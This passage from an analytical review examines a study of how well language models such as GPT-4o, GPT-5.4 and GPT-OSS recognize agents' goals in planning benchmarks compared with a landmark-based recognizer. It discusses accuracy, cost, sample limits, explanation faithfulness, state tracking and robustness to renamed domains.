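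The gap affects the size of GPT-OSS's lead but not which method is ahead on accuracy or precision. If GPT-OSS had failed all 59 problems, its accuracy would be 58%, still well above the landmark recognizer's 44.8%. If it had returned only the true goal every time, its precision would rise to 37.6%, still slightly below the landmark recognizer's 39.4%.

### Results with every action visible

The strongest result for any of the language models was GPT-OSS's at full observability, where it included the true goal in 158 of 163 problems, compared with 161 for the landmark recognizer. GPT-OSS returned slightly more goals on average (1.3 against 1.2) but had higher precision (94.2% against 89.1%). Its extra goals came from a few long answers, while the landmark recognizer's came from shorter ties in more problems. Precision is averaged over problems, so a long answer lowers the score for only one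 problem.

The lead comes mainly from blocks world, which has 92 of the 163 problems. If each domain counts equally, the two score almost the same, at 92.7% and 92.3%.

The landmark recognizer also did better in 2019. With the threshold at zero and every action visible, Pereira and colleagues found the true goal in every problem from these four domains and returned 1.09 goals on average. They didn't report precision, but it was at least 95%, slightly above that of GPT-OSS. Each extra goal lowers a problem's precision by at most 50 percentage points, so an average of 0.09 extra goals lowers average precision by at most about 4.5 points.

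It isn't clear why the 2026 run was worse. It missed the true goal in two Dock-Worker Robots problems, although Pereira and colleagues had proved that the true goal always ranks first when every action is visible, unless one candidate goal is part of another. The scoring formula may have been different, since Gusmão and colleagues describe a simple share of completed landmarks instead of the 2019 goal completion score.

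GPT-5.4 missed the true goal in 35 of the 163 problems, even though it only needed to follow the actions to the end. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that models that rival planners at planning can fail badly at goal recognition in the same domain. The evidence for this is weak because Corrêa and colleagues tested an earlier model, GPT-5, on different problems.

The reasoning setting may also have lowered GPT-5.4's performance. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4*, the model doesn't reason before it answers unless users turn reasoning on. Gusmão and colleagues don't report the setting, but GPT-5.4's outputs were only slightly longer than GPT-4o's, which suggests that the researchers used the default. If so, the result may be weak evidence of what GPT-5.4 can do when it reasons first.

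The same uncertainty affects the argument that recognition is easier than planning for language models. To test that argument, researchers would need to give one model both tasks with the same domains and settings, but this study included only recognition.

### Time and cost

The landmark recognizer took about 3 seconds per problem, GPT-4o about 10 seconds and GPT-5.4 about 16 seconds. GPT-OSS took around two minutes and Qwen eight to ten minutes. These times reflect the hardware as well as the models, since GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 ran in data centres while GPT-OSS and Qwen ran on a local machine with an older 11 GB graphics card. GPT-OSS would be too slow to follow an agent that acts every few seconds, though it was about ten times faster than the 2010 cost-based method was in the 2019 tests.

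Gusmão and colleagues also compare how the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem. Once the landmarks are known, the landmark recognizer's computation grows with the number of goals, landmarks and observations. They describe a language model's computation as a single pass over the prompt, so that it depends mostly on the prompt's length. This description omits the computation needed to generate the answer. A language model runs again for each token it generates, and GPT-OSS generated several times as much text as it read.

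The commercial models cost one or two cents per problem. OpenAI's product page for GPT-5.4 lists a price of $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. At that price, GPT-5.4's answers to all 1,879 problems cost about $44. The complete benchmark has roughly three times as many problems, so one run over all 15 domains would cost perhaps $150. Cost limited the study to four domains, but a larger test with GPT-5.4 now looks affordable.

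### Limits of the sample

Blocks world accounts for 246 of the 429 problems at each level of partial observability, so it dominates the pooled figures. Some other groups have only 15 or 28 problems. At full observability, GPT-OSS and the landmark recognizer each solved 26 of the 28 Dock-Worker Robots problems. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for that success rate runs from about 77% to 98%.

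Even in the larger groups, many problems are not independent of each other. The 429 problems at each partial level come from only 163 plans, because most plans appear up to three times with different actions removed. A model that fails on one version of a plan may fail on the others for the same reason.

The mix of domains also changes between observability levels. Campus makes up 3% of the problems at the partial levels and 9% at full observability, and GPT-4o solved every Campus problem. Without Campus, its accuracy falls slightly, from 42% at 10% observability to 39% at full observability, whereas the pooled table shows a flat result.

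Gusmão and colleagues ran each model once on each problem and report no error bars. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a gap as small as the 11 problems between GPT-5.4 and the landmark recognizer at 10% observability could easily be chance.

The benchmark has also been public since 2017, so its problems may have been in some of the models' training data. Corrêa and colleagues generated new tasks to reduce this risk. Memorized answers would have inflated the language models' scores, although GPT-4o's poor results suggest that it had memorized few.

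The landmark recognizer was the only planning-based method in the comparison, and two of the study's four authors, Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi, had helped to create it. There is little sign that they favoured it, though they may have had an interest in its doing well. They ran it only at its strictest threshold, and its results at full observability were worse than those from 2019. A better version was also available. *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues, 2023) found that the recognizer improves when it ignores landmarks that already hold in the initial state. These count as achieved before the agent has acted, so they provide no evidence about its goal.

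Three of the four language models came from OpenAI, and the fourth rarely gave a usable answer. No one appears to have published a repeat of the test with newer models, or with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the planning study.

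## How prompted models use added evidence

GPT-4o was about 44% accurate whether it saw a tenth of the actions or all of them, while GPT-OSS improved from 67% to 97%. Gusmão and colleagues see this as the difference they had predicted. They attribute GPT-4o's flat accuracy to reliance on prior knowledge of the domain, and GPT-OSS's improvement to its use of the observations.

### What the flat curve hides

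GPT-4o's accuracy barely moved, but its answers did change.

| Domain | Observability | Accuracy | Goals returned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 10% | 43.5% | 5.3 | 14.1% |
| Blocks world | 100% | 41.3% | 2.0 | 26.2% |
| Driverlog | 10% | 45.2% | 2.7 | 16.9% |
| Driverlog | 100% | 46.4% | 1.3 | 35.7% |
| Dock-Worker Robots | 10% | 35.7% | 2.3 | 16.3% |
| Dock-Worker Robots | 100% | 25.0% | 1.9 | 13.1% |

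Gusmão and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's gain in precision solely to its shorter lists of goals. But deleting goals at random would not change the expected precision. GPT-4o's precision roughly doubled in blocks world and Driverlog, so it must have used some of the added actions to decide which goals to drop. Dock-Worker Robots is the only domain with no sign of this, since precision there stayed close to the 14% or so expected from random guessing.

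Prior knowledge is also a poor explanation for GPT-4o's results in blocks world. In many of the published examples, the candidate goals are towers that spell English words from top to bottom, such as POWER, COWER and PAW. In others, the order of the blocks looks arbitrary. Knowing how blocks world works gives no reason to expect one tower over another, so without observations a model should do little better than chance, about 5%. If so, GPT-4o's precision of 14% at the lowest level already depended on the one or two actions it was given.

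The study didn't test models with an empty list of observations, which would have measured the effect of prior knowledge directly. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses this kind of baseline for scientific hypotheses, measuring a model's belief before it sees any evidence and then how far the evidence shifts that belief.

In other tasks, models' accuracy sometimes barely rises as evidence is added. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), models recommended one of three flights to simulated users and could infer the users' preferences only from earlier choices. The accuracy of a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly rose from 58% after one round to 81% after five. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42%, but Llama 3 70B went from 45% to 58%. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve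 Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models came close to Bayesian updating by default, though they discounted late, weak evidence that contradicted stronger early signals. How well language models update seems to depend on the model and the task.

### Errors in the explanations

Gusmão and colleagues also looked for causes in the explanations the models gave with their scores. They published 20 excerpts, all from blocks world, out of about 7,500 answers. They chose these as illustrations and didn't count how often each error occurred.

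Some explanations contradict the scores. In one problem at 70% observability, GPT-4o wrote that the final state must have T on H, A on W and R on the table. It then gave the maximum score to the goal MOW, a tower with M on O and O on W. A and O can't both sit directly on W, so the state GPT-4o described rules out MOW.

Another error is choosing one goal too early. In one problem at 30% observability, GPT-5.4 received two actions, Stack O W and Unstack R P. It identified four candidate goals that need O on W, including the true goal. But it chose PAW because taking R off P leaves P clear, as PAW requires. PAW also needs A on W, so the agent would have to take O off again. A cost-based recognizer would penalize PAW for that detour.

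GPT-OSS made a different mistake with a tenth of the plan visible. It applied the observed actions to the initial state, compared the result with each candidate and found that all four facts of ASH held. It returned ASH alone, but ASH was only an intermediate state in the agent's plan. An agent building CASH, for example, completes ASH just before adding the C.

GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake when every action was visible. The agent picked up U, stacked it on T, picked up C and stacked it on U. This completed CUT, the true goal. GPT-5.4 identified this but chose CURT, interpreting the actions as part of a larger construction. CURT needs R between U and T, so the agent would have had to take the tower apart.

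The last group of errors involves actions that seem impossible. Given a sequence in which the agent picked up E and then C, Qwen responded that the hand was already full and did not continue. In a similar case, GPT-OSS gave all 21 candidates the same score, which counts as correct for accuracy but has a precision of only 1/21, or about 5%. GPT-5.4 handled such a gap between actions better. Given Unstack A C, Pick-up P and Stack P A, it identified that the second action couldn't directly follow the first, but still inferred PAW because P ended up on A.

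### The missing instruction

The prompt contains no warning that actions may be missing, so a model may treat the trace as complete and the last visible state as the final one, as GPT-OSS did with ASH. The prompt also doesn't indicate when a trace is complete, so GPT-5.4 couldn't tell that the agent building CUT had finished.

Apparent contradictions must have been very common. In blocks world, actions that fill the hand alternate with actions that empty it, starting from an empty hand. If each action has a 50% chance of being visible, the next visible action fits the state of the hand only when an even number of actions is missing in between, which has a probability of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. At 50% observability the average trace has about eight actions, and the chance that all eight fit is (2/3)⁸, or roughly 4%, so most traces look impossible to a reader who assumes they are complete.

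The contradictions in the traces disappear at full observability, which may partly explain why GPT-5.4's accuracy in blocks world rose from 54% at 70% observability to 77% at 100%. The extra actions also matter, since the landmark recognizer, which isn't affected by contradictions, improved from 84% to 100%.

### How far to trust the explanations

The models wrote their explanations after the scores, so the explanations can't have produced the scores. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term post-hoc rationalization for cases where a model reaches an answer and then generates reasons for it.

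Even reasoning that comes before an answer can be misleading. Studies reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that models often follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. The reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. A contradiction between GPT-4o's explanation and its score therefore doesn't reveal what caused the score.

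A better test, similar to one described in *Position* (2026), is to change the evidence cited as decisive in the model's explanation and see whether its answer changes. GPT-5.4's explanation for choosing PAW was that the agent took R off P. If removing that action from the trace still produced the answer PAW, the explanation would be wrong.

### The amount of reasoning

Differences in how much the models reasoned before answering might also explain why some curves are flat and others rise. Gusmão and colleagues treat asking for scores before the explanation as a control, and conclude that GPT-4o's flat curve is a real failure to use evidence. But GPT-OSS still reasoned before its visible answer.

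The number of tokens that each model generated suggests a large difference. The ranges below cover the averages at the five levels of observability.

| Model | Tokens generated per problem | Precision in blocks world at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 880–960 | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,130–1,240 | 59.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6,820–11,220 | 94.7% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 13,660–18,910 | 21.7% |

Much of the commercial models' output was probably the list of goals and scores. GPT-4o generated around 400 tokens per problem in Campus, which has two candidate goals, and over 1,000 in blocks world, which has about twenty. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, hidden reasoning counts as output and can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. GPT-5.4's output totals were too small to include much of it. When reasoning is turned off, OpenAI advises users to ask GPT-5.4 to outline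 its steps before answering, but this prompt asked for the reverse.

The gap between GPT-OSS and the two commercial models may therefore come more from how much the models reason than from a basic difference in how they use evidence. This is an inference, because the study didn't vary the amount of reasoning within one model.

Other studies have varied reasoning effort, and their results give some support to the idea that more reasoning improves accuracy. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on 160 problems that required inferring an explanation, as goal recognition also does. Accuracy was 86.3% with high reasoning effort and 82.5% with low effort. On the hardest third of the problems, it was 69.2% with high effort and 53.8% with low effort.

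More reasoning doesn't always help. In *MemoReason* (2026), the same model improved by 2 to 4 percentage points when reasoning effort rose from low to medium, then lost about 1.6 points at high effort. Neither comparison includes a setting with no reasoning, which would be more relevant to GPT-4o.

### Qwen's failures

Qwen produced the most output and performed worst, so long output isn't enough to perform well. In Campus, it solved all 15 problems at 70% observability and none at 100%. In Driverlog, its accuracy fell from 81% to 0% between the same two levels. This pattern is hard to explain by reasoning ability and looks more like a technical fault that affected some batches of problems.

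Gusmão and colleagues report that Qwen often used tokens but returned nothing. One possible cause is a limit on output length, since OpenAI warns that a reasoning model can use up its tokens before it writes any visible answer. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), such limits made about 95% of the answers from two reasoning models unusable. When the researchers let the models finish and then extracted the answers, at least 96% were usable.

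Qwen did fairly well when it answered. In five of the 20 combinations of domain and observability level, it returned at least 0.7 goals per problem on average, and its precision was higher than that of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in all five. In Dock-Worker Robots with every action visible, for example, Qwen scored 68%, GPT-5.4 52% and GPT-4o 13%. This comparison is selective, but it suggests that reasoning helped Qwen too when it produced an answer.

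A larger model from the same family, Qwen3.5-27B, also did well on a related task. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave models a person's plan and PDDL files and asked them to identify all of the person's goals, without providing a list of candidates. Qwen3.5-27B was generally the strongest model tested. In a planetary rover domain, it found 88% of the individual goal facts and the complete set in 52% of problems.

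### The order of the candidate goals

Gusmão and colleagues report that all four models paid less attention to goals in the middle of the candidate list, and that GPT-4o tended to favour the first one. They give no figures and didn't reorder the lists to test this. The claim about GPT-4o is plausible, since *SCOPE* (2025) found that models from the ChatGPT series chose the first of four options most often.

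In a controlled test reported in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the right answer to multiple-choice questions through all four positions. When models answered directly, without examples, accuracy varied by 15.3 percentage points for the smallest model and 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. Models that reasoned at length before answering were almost unaffected.

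In the multiple-choice questions, models generally did best when the right answer came first. When they had to find information in one of 20 documents, most did better if that document was near the beginning or the end. A list of 20 short goals resembles both tasks in some ways, so it isn't obvious which pattern to expect.

If option order has an effect of similar size on GPT-4o, it can't explain most of the gap of over 50 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-OSS at full observability, but it could matter for close comparisons. According to *Maya a1* (2026), the usual remedy is to present the options in several orders and average the results. The landmark recognizer doesn't need this because its scores don't depend on the order of the options.

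### Proposed remedies

The easiest remedy would be to say in the prompt that actions may be missing. Gusmão and colleagues note that the prompt leaves this out, but they instead propose reasoning before scoring, an explicit record of the current state, and better calibration.

The evidence for reasoning first is mixed. In *Thinking Out of Order* (2026), Yu, Fu and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve math problems, giving its answer either before or after its reasoning. Answering first reduced accuracy by up to 67% in relative terms. But Qiu and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step did not meaningfully improve their performance on the flight task. In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025), a model graded essays better when it gave the score before the reasons.

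These findings may differ because arithmetic requires intermediate results and grading an essay often doesn't. Tracking blocks through a long plan is more like arithmetic, so reasoning first seems likely to help there. Running GPT-5.4 on the same problems with reasoning turned on and off would test this directly.

The second proposal is to train models to update an explicit description of the state after every action. This could prevent errors like one GPT-5.4 made when it put a block in the wrong place in a ten-block tower, even though it could see every action. Each Stack action changes five facts, and *EnvSimBench* (2026) found that models fail badly when several parts of a state change at once. Models did better when the rules for each change were explicit. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found that training on valid plans leads models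 to represent which actions are possible and some facts about the state.

When actions are missing, though, the observations don't determine a single state to record. If the recognizer sees Unstack A C and then Pick-up B in the four-block example, A could be on the table or on D. The model would have to track several possible states or infer the missing steps. Recording the state therefore works best under full observability, where an ordinary program can also do it.

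Better calibration would make a model's scores more useful by matching them to how often the model is right. It might not improve the study's measured results, though, because only the top-scoring goals count. In the ASH example, GPT-OSS gave its chosen goal a score of only 0.109, which indicates a lot of uncertainty, but the evaluation treated it as a definite answer. A threshold like the landmark recognizer's would also count goals that score close to the top, and researchers could apply it to the existing scores.

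Training can improve how models update their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate the guesses of their Bayesian program, including its early mistakes. After five rounds, Gemma 2 9B was 76% accurate, up from 37% before training. Training on the correct answers instead gave only 61%. For goal recognition, the 2010 cost-based method could supply similar guesses to train on, at least for problems small enough for exact planning. But *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) cautions that a model can make the same choices as a Bayesian program without forming the same beliefs, so researchers would need to check its probabilities as well as its answers.

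## Long plans and long lists of candidate goals

With every action visible, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in Campus but only about half of those in Dock-Worker Robots. The table gives the accuracy Gusmão and colleagues measured in each domain at full observability.

| Domain | Actions in the plan | Candidate goals | Problems | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
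| Campus | 5.4 | 2.0 | 15 | 100% | 86.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Driverlog | 21.7 | 7.1 | 28 | 100% | 100% | 96.4% | 46.4% |
| Blocks world | 14.5 | 20.3 | 92 | 100% | 98.9% | 77.2% | 41.3% |
| Dock-Worker Robots | 51.9 | 7.3 | 28 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 53.6% | 25.0% |

The domains rank in the same order of difficulty for GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o. GPT-OSS's scores don't follow that order, and its lowest is in the easiest domain, where it missed two of 15 problems.

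### Separating length from the number of candidates

Plan length alone doesn't explain the order of GPT-5.4's scores across domains. Driverlog plans are about 50% longer than blocks world plans, yet GPT-5.4 did much better on them. The number of candidate goals doesn't explain the order either, because GPT-5.4 did better in blocks world than in Dock-Worker Robots, even though blocks world has nearly three times as many candidates. Nor do lucky guesses explain it, since a guess is least likely to be right in blocks world, but GPT-5.4 scored lowest in Dock-Worker Robots.

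Driverlog and Dock-Worker Robots come closest to a controlled comparison of plan length. Each has 28 problems, and their candidate lists are almost equally long, but the plans in Dock-Worker Robots are 2.4 times as long as those in Driverlog. GPT-5.4 solved 27 problems in Driverlog and 15 in Dock-Worker Robots, so longer plans probably make recognition harder. Longer candidate lists probably do too. Plans are shorter in blocks world than in Driverlog, which should help, but the candidate list is nearly three times as long and GPT-5.4's accuracy is 19 percentage points lower.

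Multiplying the two averages puts the domains in the right order: about 11 for Campus, 154 for Driverlog, 294 for blocks world and 379 for Dock-Worker Robots. That would make sense if a model had to check every action against every candidate. But many other formulas would also fit four domains, and the domains differ in more than these two numbers. Dock-Worker Robots has many objects that depend on each other, and blocks world has candidate goals that differ by a single block.

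Researchers could separate the effects of plan length and the number of candidate goals by deleting wrong candidates from the blocks world lists until about seven remain. Gusmão and colleagues report only averages for each domain, but researchers could also use the models' existing answers to compare long and short problems within each domain.

### The dock-worker results

Long plans are hard for some language models but not all. GPT-OSS solved 26 of the 28 Dock-Worker Robots problems, as many as the landmark recognizer, and even Qwen solved 19. GPT-5.4 solved 15, and GPT-4o solved 7, which is no better than chance.

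With 28 problems, the margin of error is up to 18 percentage points either way. The 95% confidence intervals are about 36 to 70% for GPT-5.4 and 13 to 43% for GPT-4o, both below the interval for GPT-OSS, which starts at 77%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-OSS and GPT-5.4, but it could explain Qwen's four-problem lead over GPT-5.4. It is not quite certain that GPT-5.4 does worse on Dock-Worker Robots than on blocks world, where its interval is 68 to 85%.

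The amount of text the models generated suggests one reason for the gap. GPT-OSS generated about 4,700 tokens per problem in Driverlog and 10,200 in Dock-Worker Robots, or roughly 200 per observed action in both. GPT-5.4 generated about 1,120 in Driverlog and 1,030 in Dock-Worker Robots, where the plans were more than twice as long. That is 20 tokens per action there. Many of those went to the list of scores and the explanation, which left too few to write down the state after each action.

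### Why length cuts both ways

A longer trace carries more evidence. In Dock-Worker Robots, the landmark recognizer's accuracy rose from 38% with about six visible actions to 93% with all 52. GPT-5.4's accuracy also rose, from 31% to 54%, when the average trace grew from 37 actions to the full 52.

But a recognizer that works out the final state has to apply every action correctly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, describe how small errors add up. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of getting t steps right is

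P(all t steps right) = pᵗ

If errors are independent, a model that gets each action right 99% of the time has an 80% chance of getting a whole 22-action Driverlog plan right, and a 59% chance for a 52-action Dock-Worker Robots plan. To have a 90% chance on the 52-action plan, it would need to get each action right 99.8% of the time.

A fixed error rate per action doesn't fit GPT-5.4's results, though. Its score in Dock-Worker Robots corresponds to 98.8% accuracy per action. At that rate it should have scored 84% in blocks world, where it scored 77%, and 77% in Driverlog, where it scored 96%. Either some actions are harder to apply than others, or the candidate list affects how much an error matters.

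The formula is also too pessimistic for goal recognition in general. A recognizer only has to choose the right candidate, so an error about a block that no candidate mentions does no harm. In blocks world, the last action that moved a block determines where it ends up, so when every action is visible, a recognizer can read the trace backwards and ignore most of it. The landmark recognizer doesn't track the state, so an error about one action wouldn't carry over to the next.

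### One missed effect

A small example shows how a single error can change the answer. As in the earlier four-block example, A starts on C, and B, C and D start on the table. The true goal is "A is on B, and B is on C". Another candidate is "A is on D, and B is on C".

The agent has to put A somewhere while it moves B, and it uses D instead of the tabletop, which doesn't make the plan longer. The table compares a correct record of the state with one that misses one effect of the fifth action, that A is no longer on D.

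| Action | Correct record | Record with one missed effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack A C | hand holds A | hand holds A |
| 2. Stack A D | A on D | A on D |
| 3. Pick-up B | A on D, hand holds B | A on D, hand holds B |
| 4. Stack B C | A on D, B on C | A on D, B on C |
| 5. Unstack A D | B on C, hand holds A | **A on D**, B on C, hand holds A |
| 6. Stack A B | A on B, B on C | **A on D**, A on B, B on C |

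Only the true goal holds at the end of the correct record. The faulty record ends with both candidates true, which is impossible because A can't be in two places at once. The wrong candidate was true after the fourth action, so a recognizer that fails to delete old facts will tend to favour goals that were true only partway through the plan.

Longer plans give more opportunities for this, especially when the agent builds something and takes it apart again. The trace that led GPT-5.4 to misplace a block in a ten-block tower contained several such reversals. One misplaced block can make three of the tower's nine "on" facts wrong. The tower GPT-5.4 described exactly matched a wrong candidate on the list.

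### MARPLE, an early test with two candidates

In *MARPLE*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested inference over long sequences, always with two candidates. Two agents move around a simulated household, each with its own task, such as doing the laundry or getting a snack. The recognizer must decide which agent caused a particular change, such as the washing machine turning on. It answers again after each additional tenth of the sequence, and the main measure is how much of the sequence it needs to reach 80% accuracy. The test used ten households for each of five pairs of tasks.

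The strongest program in the test worked by simulation:

1. It trained a neural network on each agent's past behaviour to predict the agent's next move.
2. From the current situation, it simulated 100 possible futures for each agent.
3. It counted the share of futures in which each agent caused the change, f_A and f_B, and converted them into a probability:

P(A) = exp(5 · f_A) / (exp(5 · f_A) + exp(5 · f_B))

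If agent A causes the change in 60 of its futures and agent B in 20, the probability that A did it is 88%. Like the cost-based recognizers, this program works out what each candidate would lead to, but it uses learned habits instead of assuming that agents are efficient.

Two human experts needed 48% of the sequence to reach 80% accuracy. The best version of the simulation program, which also used sounds and the agents' stated intentions, needed 58%, and GPT-4 needed 95%. In households not in its training data, the simulation program needed 81%.

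The GPT-4 result is weak evidence about long sequences because each prompt described only the current moment and the one before it, while the experts watched everything from the start. Halfway through one sequence, both agents were standing next to a lamp that was on. The simulation program assigned a 90% probability to the correct agent because that agent always turned on the light before picking up a plant. GPT-4 had no information about such habits and chose the wrong agent.

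The test used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and no one appears to have published MARPLE scores for newer models.

### Newer measurements of state tracking

More recent studies have directly measured how well models follow a long sequence of actions. *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) gave models a text description of a grid world and a list of an agent's moves. The models had to state the agent's final position and direction. The paper's current version includes models from 2026. The table shows how often the models were right.

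| Model | 1–3 actions | 11–15 actions | 16–25 actions | 26 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 96% | 92% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 47% |

GPT-5.4 can therefore apply the rules but makes mistakes in tracking long sequences, much as it seems to do in Dock-Worker Robots. Malek and colleagues left reasoning at each model's default setting, which for GPT-5.4 means no reasoning before the answer. Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, seemed to reason for four to six minutes by default. Comparing Kimi-K2.5 with GPT-5.4 is therefore partly comparing a model that reasons before answering with one that doesn't, and the same may be true of comparing GPT-OSS with GPT-5.4.

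The same study gives some evidence that language models find following a plan easier than making one. GPT-5.4 succeeded only 8% of the time when it had to find a route itself and the reference solution took 21 to 30 actions. The two tasks used different grids, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that involves no planning. They gave models a list of common words with a number for each, then a series of those words, and asked for the total. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than six words at once with 80% accuracy. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Both exceed the 52 actions in an average Dock-Worker Robots plan, but adding a number is simpler than updating several facts, and the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

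They also found that inserting wrong totals into the record of earlier turns caused models without reasoning, including larger ones, to make more new mistakes. Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family were unaffected. A recognizer that writes down the state after every action, as Gusmão and colleagues propose, could have the same problem if it doesn't reason about each update.

Knowing what a single action does is not enough to follow a whole plan. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could list all the effects of one action. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 72%, so a better grasp of individual actions can't easily explain why GPT-OSS did so much better at goal recognition.

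On another task, finding the first impossible action in a plan, GPT-4o scored 62% and GPT-OSS-20B only 14%. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-OSS's strong results on long plans. One possible reason is that Kokel and colleagues limited its output to 4,000 tokens, less than half of what it used in Dock-Worker Robots. They also counted an answer as wrong if it was off by one position, as most of the errors by OpenAI's o1-preview on this task were.

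*ProRAC* (2025) reports results on an easier, multiple-choice version of the benchmark. GPT-4o scored 80 to 100% on the effects of single actions, but only 30 to 40% on checking whole plans in four of six domains. Having the model work out the state one action at a time raised the score for whole plans from 40% to 90% in a ferry domain, but lowered it from 90% to 30% in a mining domain. Each figure seems to come from only ten questions, but the results suggest that recording the state explicitly doesn't always help.

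Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked for the abilities behind such scores. They gave the 1,040 questions of ACPBench Hard to open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters and compared several statistical models of the answers. The one that offered the best balance of fit and simplicity has two abilities:

P(right answer) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

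Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's abilities, and b₁ and b₂ measure how much of each a question requires. Because the two terms are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. One ability, identifying which actions are possible and what they change, improved with model size and longer reasoning. The other, identifying which facts can ever become true and which are landmarks, barely improved with either.

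Reading a complete trace mainly requires the ability to apply actions, while filling the gaps in a partial one is closer to finding landmarks. If Huang and colleagues' result carries over to goal recognition, larger models and more reasoning should help most when every action is visible. GPT-OSS fits this pattern, since it matched the landmark recognizer on complete traces but fell behind at 10% observability when both returned the same number of goals. However, Huang and colleagues didn't test GPT-OSS, and one model isn't enough to show whether their result carries over.

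## Unfamiliar names, inefficient agents and wrong observations

Gusmão and colleagues tested language models on problems in which actions and objects had their usual names, planners had generated much of the behaviour, and every recorded action had really happened. These conditions may not all hold outside a benchmark. Unfamiliar names should affect only language models. Inefficient agents are mainly a problem for recognizers that compare costs, and wrong observations can mislead any recognizer.

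### Renaming a domain

Researchers can test how much a language model depends on names by replacing them all with random strings and leaving the logic alone. The Stack action from blocks world might then look like this:

```
(:action qv7
  :parameters   (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (m3k ?x) (t9p ?y))
  :effect       (and (d2w ?x ?y) (t9p ?x) (z8r)
                     (not (m3k ?x)) (not (t9p ?y))))
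```

A planner only checks whether symbols match, so it finds the same plans, costs and landmarks after the names change. A language model's training data contains many descriptions of stacking blocks but none of "qv7", so the model has to work from the definition.

In early 2023, language models could barely plan even with ordinary names. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 and the BLOOM model on blocks world. Only about 3% of the plans were executable and reached the goal, and people did much better on the same tasks. Gusmão and colleagues report that in early tests like this, performance collapsed entirely once researchers disguised the names.

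Corrêa and colleagues repeated the renaming test with newer models on their 360 planning tasks.

| Planner or model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
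| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

All the language models did worse overall with random names, but the strongest did only slightly worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Each model had one attempt per task, so small differences within a domain may be due to chance. For instance, Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 blocks world tasks with random names and 35 with ordinary ones.

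Random names don't disguise a domain completely. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified blocks world and three other domains from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar tasks in its training data. It never identified the other four. With random names, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group of domains, which suggests that identifying a domain did little to prevent the drop.

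Gusmão and colleagues left the same test of goal recognition for future work, and no one appears to have published one since. They argue that recognition draws on general knowledge. If so, renaming could harm recognition more than planning. The harm should be greatest when few actions are visible, because a model given the complete trace can still apply each action's definition in turn.

The planning results don't settle how the models in the recognition study would do. GPT-4.1's failure is a bad sign for GPT-4o, which is older and also answers without long reasoning, though GPT-4.1 had solved few tasks to begin with. GPT-OSS reasons at length, but so does DeepSeek-R1, which lost 41% of its solved tasks. A direct test would be simple, because the landmark recognizer's existing scores would still serve as the baseline.

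### How a detour misleads a recognizer

Suppose the agent in the four-block example is pursuing goal 2, with D on A and B on C. It rests B on A for a moment, perhaps to look at C, and then carries on:

1. Unstack A C
2. Put-down A
3. Pick-up B
4. Stack B A
5. Unstack B A
6. Stack B C
7. Pick-up D
8. Stack D A

Actions 4 and 5 achieve nothing, so the plan has eight actions instead of six. The next table shows the results of the 2010 cost-based method with β = 1 and equal priors. Δ is the cost of a plan that contains the observations minus the cost of one that doesn't.

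| Actions seen | Δ for goal 1 | Δ for goal 2 | Probability of goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 | 0.12 |
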